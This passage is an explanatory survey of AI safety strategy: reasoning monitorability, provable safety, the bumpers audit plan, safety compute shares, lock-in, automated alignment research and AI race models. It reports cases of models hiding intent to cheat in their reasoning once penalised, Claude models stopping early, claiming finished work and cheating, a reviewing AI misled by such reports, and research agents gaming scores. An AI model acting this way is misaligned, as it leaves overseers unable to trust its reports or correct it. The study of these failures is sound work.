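Readability can also decline while the model still reasons in words. A developer that wants the reasoning to look tidy or polite may train on the text itself. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning, even though it brings some benefits at first. A developer that follows this advice gives up an easy way to make its model look better, but keeps a record it can use to find out what went wrong.

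OpenAI later tested how much of their reasoning its own and other companies' models still revealed. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made them much harder to monitor. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer could therefore run a smaller model for longer to match a larger model's ability and see more of its reasoning, but this would take more computing. A company can pay this alignment tax in small amounts and stop whenever a rival cuts its prices.

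Developers have kept the basic design, and in late 2026 monitors can still read the reasoning of frontier models, but it is less clear how much that text leaves out. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to align the first human-level systems, proposes relying on reasoning text only "to the limited extent" that it is transparent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 skipped part of a job, they typically gave no reason anywhere in their visible output.

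### Safety with a proof

The most ambitious proposal would treat AI the way engineers treat aircraft software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed that an AI should come with a proof that it meets a stated safety standard. The proof needs a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI affects, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier to check that the AI's behaviour in the model stays within those limits.

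An insulin pump shows how this would work. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with a margin for differences between people. The safety standard might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stays below 1 in 100,000 a year. A powerful AI then writes a dosing program and a proof that the program meets the standard. A small, simple checker verifies the proof line by line, and the pump runs only programs that pass. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a sound checker rejects false proofs even if the AI is dishonest.

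This is a much stronger promise than testing can give, since tests cover only the cases somebody tried. But it applies only inside the world model. If the patient starts taking a drug that the model leaves out, the proof is still valid but the patient may be in danger. More generally, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes, and that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use.

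Proving software correct used to take too much work for most programs. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Proving that it meets its specification took about 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, no company would have tried to verify a large program that changes every week. AI models can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and proofs about programs are often long and tedious rather than deep. AI can therefore take over much of the labour that made verified software rare. AI-written proofs also suit the proposal especially well, because the checker makes it safe to accept them even from an AI that nobody trusts.

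The rest of the proposal has gained much less. Even an AI that is brilliant at proofs needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical model of how a city responds to a flood of persuasive messages, or a formula that separates helping a person from manipulating one. It is also hard to prove things about the frontier model itself because, as Dung and Mai put it, neural networks are highly non-linear models of processes that are often chaotic, such as human behaviour. The most immediate uses are therefore in the software around the AI, the programs it writes, and narrow machines like the pump. A developer could prove, for instance, that an agent's container never opens a network connection, provided the hardware works as specified. Such a proof would make the agent safer but wouldn't show that it is aligned.

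Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI systems with safety guarantees. Frontier developers could not have shipped a general-purpose assistant with such a guarantee, because nobody could specify what it should cover. A guaranteed system built for one job competes with other machines that do that job, but it puts little competitive pressure on general-purpose chatbots that have no guarantee.

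### Do the safeguards fail together?

No design discussed so far is certain to work, which suggests using several at once. Engineers call this defence in depth. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. But if they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

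Dung and Mai asked which of these cases is closer to the truth for seven alignment techniques. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One is that nobody will pay its alignment tax. The other six are:

- AI abilities grow too great or jump too suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AIs collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely.
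- Checking work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these six could defeat each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Would its cost prevent its use? | Conditions that could defeat it, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers by written rules | No | 6 |
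| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person judges | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | No | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits up tasks for AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A predictor without goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

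The cheap techniques that companies already use share almost all their weaknesses, because they all adjust an already trained text predictor and rely on someone judging its answers. Adding AI feedback to human feedback may improve a model's everyday behavior, but it does little to protect against models that have learned to fake good behavior. Companies are least likely to pay for the techniques that have few weaknesses.

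The counts are rough. In their discussion, Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification may also be open to deception and collusion, which would raise its count from one to three. They also say that very high ability is a weakness of Scientist AI, since even an AI without goals might manipulate people or help someone who wants to do harm, but their table marks this as unclear. More importantly, counting conditions treats them all as equally likely. A technique with one weakness can be worse than one with five if that single weakness is nearly certain to matter. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

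People disagree about the safest known design partly because they are answering different questions. Scientist AI would, in theory, be the least dangerous system once built, but its cost may rule it out if the question is which technique would most reduce the danger, given that companies must choose to use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which don't have to keep up with rivals, could build it. They also point out that debate and representation engineering have nearly opposite weaknesses, so that only dangerous generalisation defeats both. Using the two together might give a company much of the protection at moderate cost, but it is not yet known whether they work together, or whether debate works at all in a frontier model.

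There is therefore no single safest design that developers could use but have rejected. Developers can add readable reasoning and internal monitoring to an ordinary model, while Scientist AI would require replacing much of the training process. Proof works where someone can define safety exactly. A careful developer would want to combine these approaches in a way that suits what its AI is for.

### Training today's models with care

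Many people at frontier companies would say that the best design known is the one they already have, if they check it thoroughly. Anthropic's essay on bumpers makes this case for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

The developer starts with an ordinary text predictor and trains it by existing methods to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points, teams audit the model, some by examining its internal workings and others by putting it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and sends it back to be fixed if there is a serious warning. Anthropic followed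 a small version of this procedure with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

The essay argues that developers won't wait for strong, principled arguments that a model is safe, because a deep science of alignment could take many years and they face competition and weak regulation. In the time available, it argues, building half a dozen good checks would probably give a developer more confidence than working on theory. To evade these checks, a misaligned model about as capable as a person would have to keep its intentions from showing in its internal workings, written reasoning and behaviour all at once, and also tell real opportunities from tests.

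Repeated retraining weakens the checks, as the essay acknowledges. Suppose that every attempt produces a misaligned model and that the checks miss one such model in a hundred. A developer that keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually accept a misaligned one, and the chance of this happening within 50 attempts is about 40%. The same checks are far more reassuring if most attempts produce aligned models. Anthropic thinks that an excellent set of checks might remain reliable through thousands of rounds of retraining, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks. How far the checks can be trusted therefore depends on how often ordinary training goes wrong, which is what the two sides disagree about.

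Redwood Research's account of working with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is evidence that these models go wrong fairly often in undramatic ways. On large or hard-to-check jobs, they stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making that clear. When a second AI reviewed the work, it sometimes believed a misleading write-up and concluded that the job was done. Redwood thinks this happened because training rewarded work that looked good to whoever was grading it, and doesn't think the models were pursuing secret goals. It also says that its own use was far from typical, with long, difficult tasks and little supervision.

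For the bumpers plan, detecting such faults looks feasible so far, as Anthropic hoped, but correcting them looks harder. A user found these faults in ordinary work, and a model that had skipped something would usually admit it when asked. Companies had strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, but the methods they used to shape their models' character had not fixed it. In April 2026 Redwood Research gave a 70% chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. Alignment research is work of that kind, and the plan relies on the first human-level systems to do much of it, because Anthropic expects its checks to become unreliable once models are far better than people at reasoning.

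The plan does not avoid the alignment tax either. Each failed audit can mean discarding part of an expensive training run, and the essay acknowledges that aligning even a human-level model might be enormously slow and costly. In that case, the plan would work only if rivals and regulators gave the developer enough time, which the more radical designs also require.

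## Whether the safer design is ready in time

A safer design can lose to a riskier one if it is ready later, even if it would have won had both been ready at the same time. By then, the riskier design may have customers and tools that make it hard to displace. The delay depends on how many people work on the safer design and how many chips they have. AI models also do a growing share of the research on both designs, and they may speed up one more than the other.

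### How much effort goes into safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But compute is a poor measure of effort. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. For example, someone who studies transcripts for signs of deception may need only a few chips.

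Still, 6% is low compared with what others have asked for or promised. Bengio and many colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. But if OpenAI's compute has doubled every year since, that fifth was only 2.5% of what the company had in 2026.

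All such figures depend on what counts as safety work. For example, a technique that helps a model notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research, because companies have a motive to relabel capability work as safety work.

The same problem affects counts of people. The forum post *PSA* argued that "almost nobody" works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed little more than the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. It left out people who test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards or improve the behaviour of current models. One reply put the number at a few hundred by including people whose research on today's models should carry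 over to stronger ones.

The two sides largely agree about who is doing what, but disagree about whether methods developed on current models will still work on much more capable ones. If the methods won't, most of those few hundred people are working on a different problem from making the more capable models safe. Even the more optimistic side agreed in its reply that incremental improvements have attracted far more investment than methods meant to work at any level of ability.

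### A model of how to share compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, worked out what a larger share for safety might achieve. A single company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. The chance of losing control of the AI in any month is roughly

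danger = (risk from models in use + risk per step up × speed of progress) × e^(−K)

K is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the danger. It grows at a rate that depends on s, the share of compute that goes to safety:

monthly gain in K = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

At safety's starting share of 5%, the gain is 0.086 a month, enough to halve the danger from a given level of capability in about eight months. Half of this learning comes from work that needs no compute of its own, such as studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 37%.

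Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results therefore follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. In the last two rows of the table, customers give up the same total value of service, and the share for capability research stays at 50%.

| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
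| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Steady increase | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Early increase | Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway to the endpoint | 51% |

The early increase does better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later danger. Customers also lose least from an increase at that stage, when models are weak and the company has few chips.

Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to each level for longer and delays better service for customers. In the baseline, allowing these cuts as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

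But the answer changes if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, because a cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that extra compute for safety should come from capability research. However, some of the 73% served free users, so the research share could be below 64%.

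The model represents competition only as a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late, and it includes no rival that reacts. It shows what a company could gain from spending more on safety early, but not whether a company in a close race would do so.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Users find its faults, for instance, and other companies make tools for it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this can hand a market to the worse of two technologies. Buyers with different tastes arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment:

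value to a buyer = starting value + r × number of earlier buyers of the same technology

Suppose the technologies are a standard AI design and a safer one, and r is 2 points. Half of all buyers are hurried, and give the standard design a starting value of 12 and the safer one 9. The other half are careful, and give the standard design 6 and the safer one 15. On average the safer design is worth 3 points more. But the standard design goes on sale first, and three buyers take it because there is nothing else to buy. The next five might go like this:

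| Buyer | Type | Value of standard design | Value of safer design | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hurried | 18 | 9 | Standard |
| 5 | Careful | 14 | 15 | Safer |
| 6 | Hurried | 20 | 11 | Standard |
| 7 | Hurried | 22 | 11 | Standard |
| 8 | Careful | 18 | 17 | Standard |

Buyer 8 would have preferred the safer design if both designs had the same number of earlier buyers, but the standard design is now five buyers ahead. From here on everyone chooses the standard design, and its advantage grows with each sale. If the safer design had been the one with six earlier buyers, it would have been worth 27 points to buyer 8.

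The standard design wins for good once it is five buyers ahead, and the safer design wins once it is two ahead. If both went on sale on the same day, the standard design would have a two in seven chance of winning, but its head start of three buyers raises that to five in seven.

Delay also makes the outcome more expensive to change. A subsidy of 2 points would have persuaded buyer 8 to take the safer design, but a careful buyer ten places later would need more than 21 points.

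### The case of nuclear reactors

Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that something like this happened to nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canada used heavy water. Cowan reported that many engineers thought light water inferior to these alternatives.

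In Cowan's account, light water won because the US Navy wanted a compact submarine reactor quickly and paid to develop one. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the naval design was the one ready to adapt, and it became the basis of the Shippingport plant, which opened in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but gained experience with each one. By the time other designs were ready to compete, light water was well established. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

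The history is better established than the claim that the worse technology won. Nobody can observe how the alternatives would have performed with equal investment. Arthur, who also used the reactor example, cited an article by Harold Agnew in favour of gas-cooled reactors, but Agnew was then running a company that built them. That company's Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado performed poorly and closed in 1989. Britain's Dungeness B gas-cooled station, ordered in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors did much better and are stronger evidence for Cowan's argument. A defender of Cowan could also blame the gas-cooled plants' failures on inexperience, which the theory predicts for a design that few people build.

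The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, raised the more general objection that an outcome people later regret was a mistake only if someone could have known better at the time and done something about it. The Navy's choice was sensible for submarines, and the utilities that followed bought the reactor with the most experience behind it. The objection therefore weakens Cowan's case as a criticism of those buyers. It matters less for AI safety, where the worry is that sensible choices by each company could add up to a bad result.

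### Models, chips and software

AI companies replace their best models within months, whereas a nuclear reactor runs for decades. Customers can often switch to a rival's model with small changes to their own software. Lock-in to any one model is therefore weak, and a safer model that was also better or cheaper could win customers quickly.

Lock-in is stronger in the hardware. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better. Today's large language models suit chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and companies order these chips far in advance. Anthropic states in its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, and warns that leased equipment may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs.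 A safer design that ran badly on those chips would be at a serious disadvantage.

None of the proposals described so far clearly has that problem. Scientist AI is a neural network and could be trained on the same chips. Readable reasoning and monitoring work with existing models. Developers can also switch chips under enough pressure, as Meituan showed when it trained a model entirely on Chinese ones.

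The standard design's most lasting advantage may be that researchers have spent years learning to train, test and monitor language models. Much of that knowledge would be useless for a very different system. One commenter on *PSA* thought theoretical alignment research was in a slump because it is hard to see how the work applies to language models. Another replied that the Alignment Research Center's theory should apply to them directly. Either way, a safer design that builds on existing models will be ready sooner than one that replaces them.

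### AI researchers working on alignment

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网. Separate Claude models produced this figure by studying and grading the tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half, reasoning that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

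AI can speed up safety work too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on one chip for about half an hour and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

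For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, which could learn from each attempt and keep the best of about 150, while the researchers submitted an idea without ever seeing how it performed. But the agents were also far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

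In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is encouraging for any plan in which each generation of models helps align the next, though the audit covered only the ten known faults.

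The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They also tended to favor approaches that were already popular, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used one training method that builds on an earlier paper. This is useful for improving existing designs but not for finding new ones.

### Judging what is worth trying

Every fault in that study came with a test that scored each attempt, but much of alignment research has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can tell a good safety proposal from a bad one. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals, all cases where the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed.

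The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that another human expert would agree on 77%. They based this estimate on which proposal got higher scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reported a November rerun in which two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it.

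The weakness doesn't seem to be confined to safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked six models to propose research based on work published in four fields by 2025, then compared the proposals with work published in those fields in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in the 2026 work. They could find the topics people were working on, but rarely the concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody pursued may still be good, so this test measures similarity to human researchers more than quality.

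### Would automation change the order?

Shlegeris's readers disagreed about whether it is enough for a safer AI to be good at alignment research. Some thought such an AI would lose a race against AIs doing capability research, where progress is easier to measure. One commenter on *PSA* offered a narrower version of the hopeful view, that researchers may need methods for aligning only the earliest superintelligent AIs, if those AIs have enough time to work out how to align their successors.

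Chen and colleagues partly share the worry about a race. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If so, alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

Suppose the company Birch needs 24 months to develop the safer design: 16 for work that tests can score and 8 for work that depends on judgement. Its competitor Alder needs 18 months for the standard design, 15 for testable work and 3 for judgement. If AI makes only the testable work ten times faster, Birch needs 9.6 months and Alder 4.5. Birch's delay shrinks only from six months to about five, and Birch now takes more than twice as long as Alder instead of a third longer. Those five months also matter more, because capability is advancing faster. If AI made judgement ten times faster as well, Birch would finish only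 18 days after Alder.

So the hope depends on models becoming good at judging safety research soon enough, and on companies giving them time to do it before training something much stronger. Gan's main results assume that the danger ends after 18 months, for example because the final AI helps to align its successors. In one variant where the danger continues, a policy of steadily higher safety spending leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

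### Speeding up the safer technology

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that they arrive in a different order. The policy can work without permanently stopping a dangerous technology. In the original example of Alder and Birch, it would be enough to finish Birch seven months sooner, or to finish it four months sooner and delay Alder by three.

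In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished technologies that make a risky one safer from substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Scientist AI could be either, as a guard on other companies' agents or as a replacement for them. A guard can help even if it arrives after the agents, but a replacement that arrives late has to overcome whatever lead the agents have built up.

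Governments and charities can speed up work on a safer design on their own, by paying for research that companies neglect. Slowing work on a riskier design usually requires rules or an agreement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an illustrative case in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

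The main difficulty is that safety research often makes AI more capable too, as training with human feedback did. If a project brings the safer design forward by six months and the standard one by eight, the standard design gains two months relative to the safer one. Gan compared several things a regulator might not know about safety research, and found that learning whether it also advances capability was worth more than learning whether it was unusually unproductive. A funder would therefore do best to favour work that helps the safer design but is of little use to the standard one, and to fund it before the standard design has a large lead.

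## A one-shot race in which caution costs speed

Competition presses harder on some developers than on others. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a developer's chance of winning rises if it puts a little more into winning while its rivals change nothing. If skipping a month of tests would raise Alder's chance of beating Birch from 50% to 60%, the pressure is strong. If Alder is two years ahead or two years behind, skipping the tests would hardly change its chances. The slope is also flat if winning depends only on luck.

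Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into the best-known model of an AI race, first published in 2013. In their model, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The teams then simultaneously choose a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk because those teams never finish their AIs.

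A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

µ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being careless. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point. That will rarely change the winner if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one when the first takes no precautions and the second takes them all.

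### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this case, since groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All the teams face the same choice and settle on the same s, so each has a 1 in n chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Competitive pressure in this case is therefore 1/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But if the team wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

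se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. The teams stop cutting safety there because winning is worth less when the AI is more dangerous. As s falls, each further cut benefits a team less but harms it just as much. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning at the rate 1/µ, but a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, which now happens one time in five instead of one in two.

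### When teams know their strength

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. Alder leads Birch by 0.3 and e = 1. If Alder chose a safety of 0.8, Birch could win by choosing just under 0.5. It would then have nearly a 50% chance of success, which is better than losing, since losing is worth nothing to it. Alder therefore has to lower its own safety until Birch no longer gains by overtaking. If Alder's lead is Δ, Birch can win with a safety just under s − Δ, or lose and get s(1 − e). These are equal when

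s = Δ/e

Alder chooses this level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a level of 0.3, so the stronger team wins but still has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases when µ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
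|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it has little to lose by taking extra risk, and it cuts its precautions heavily. Sometimes all the teams are weak, and then a careless one wins. Strong teams aren't careful enough to make up for this. With two teams and e = 1, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety of only 0.75, the level that every team would choose if it knew nothing. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader could lose by being careful.

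The one advantage of public knowledge is that a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful. At e = 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety, and 44% of races between two teams have a lead that large. At e = 1, the leader needs a full point, which occurs in only 11% of these races. A team that knows only its own capability can't see its lead, so it takes some risk in almost every race.

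This is why public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low. If e is 0.01, the chance of disaster is below 1% with public knowledge but 15% with private knowledge. If a weak team wins, it has beaten a weaker team that would have taken even more risk, so even a weak team that hardly minds losing has no reason to stand aside.

Private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge when µ is large enough. At e = 0.5, the switch happens at a µ of about 1.67. At µ = 5, two teams have a 10% chance of disaster with public knowledge and 3% with private knowledge, because both teams are much less often weak than close in capability. Adding teams can lower the risk further when knowledge is private. With five teams and the same µ, the chance of disaster is 1.3%, because a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

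### Testing the assumptions

The model has one prize, and the race ends when somebody wins it. It can therefore help with the claim about order, but not the claim about persistence, because it assumes nobody builds a second AI. Each team also moves only once, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) classes this and some later models as static games, but studies a race in which rivals keep responding over time. A real company could add precautions after a frightening test result, or slow down once a competitor had stopped.

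The scale of enmity is another questionable assumption. At e = 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. That may describe two companies if the disaster is a ruined product launch, but hardly if it is human extinction. Even people at war with Nazi Germany did not all feel this way. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that when Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that a bomb might make the oceans explode, his first reaction was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was just under that. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. The rows of the table with e = 0.5 are probably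 a better guide to companies whose leaders fear extinction, though nobody has measured their enmity.

In the model, safety also only slows a team down. But training with human feedback made chatbots both safer and easier to sell, and companies can compete on that kind of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms that pay for access to a provider's AI. The firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profit, but competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. This result applies to safety that attracts customers, while Armstrong and colleagues' model fits precautions that customers can't see or won't pay for.

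### Does another competitor make things worse?

In Polborn's own model, every developer ends up with a product, and any one of them can cause the catastrophe. Each developer chooses how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown level the AI destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses business without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium they all choose the same amount of freedom.

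The developer that most wants to win sets that level. Let π be how much it values winning, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and let α measure how strongly the market favours the most powerful AI. In Polborn's worked example, where risk rises steadily with freedom, the best equilibrium with N developers has

odds of catastrophe = (N − 1)απ ÷ (N(N + π))

Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, so π = 0.1. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% if α = 3 and 42% if α = 30. A strong enough advantage for the most powerful AI can therefore make developers extremely reckless, even when they fear the catastrophe far more than they want the prize. These figures are for the safer of two equilibria. In the other, which always exists, every developer takes the maximum risk.

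Extra developers reduce the risk of catastrophe. With five instead of two, it falls from 6.7% to 4.5% when α is 3, and from 42% to 32% when α is 30. Competitive pressure falls because a small increase in freedom is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while each developer still has about as much to lose from recklessness, because it dies in the catastrophe whoever would have won. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, so each team has less to lose from its own recklessness as the number of teams grows. Much of the disagreement about the effect of extra developers therefore depends on whether a losing developer's AI can also cause the disaster.

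Polborn's result holds when the catastrophe would be at least as bad as winning would be good, and when the newcomers are no more eager to win than the most eager developer already there. With α = 3, adding a third developer with π = 0.1 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6.7% to 6.1%, but adding one with π = 0.2 raises it to 11%. A larger field is more likely to include somebody unusually reckless, so in practice new entrants could easily raise the risk.

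Polborn later co-wrote a model that points the other way. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint used no resources.

The newer model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are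 few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each company instead brings its own danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated. This is a reason for caution about Polborn's more comforting result, because the industry can become more dangerous even when each company is less reckless.

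### Luck and secrecy

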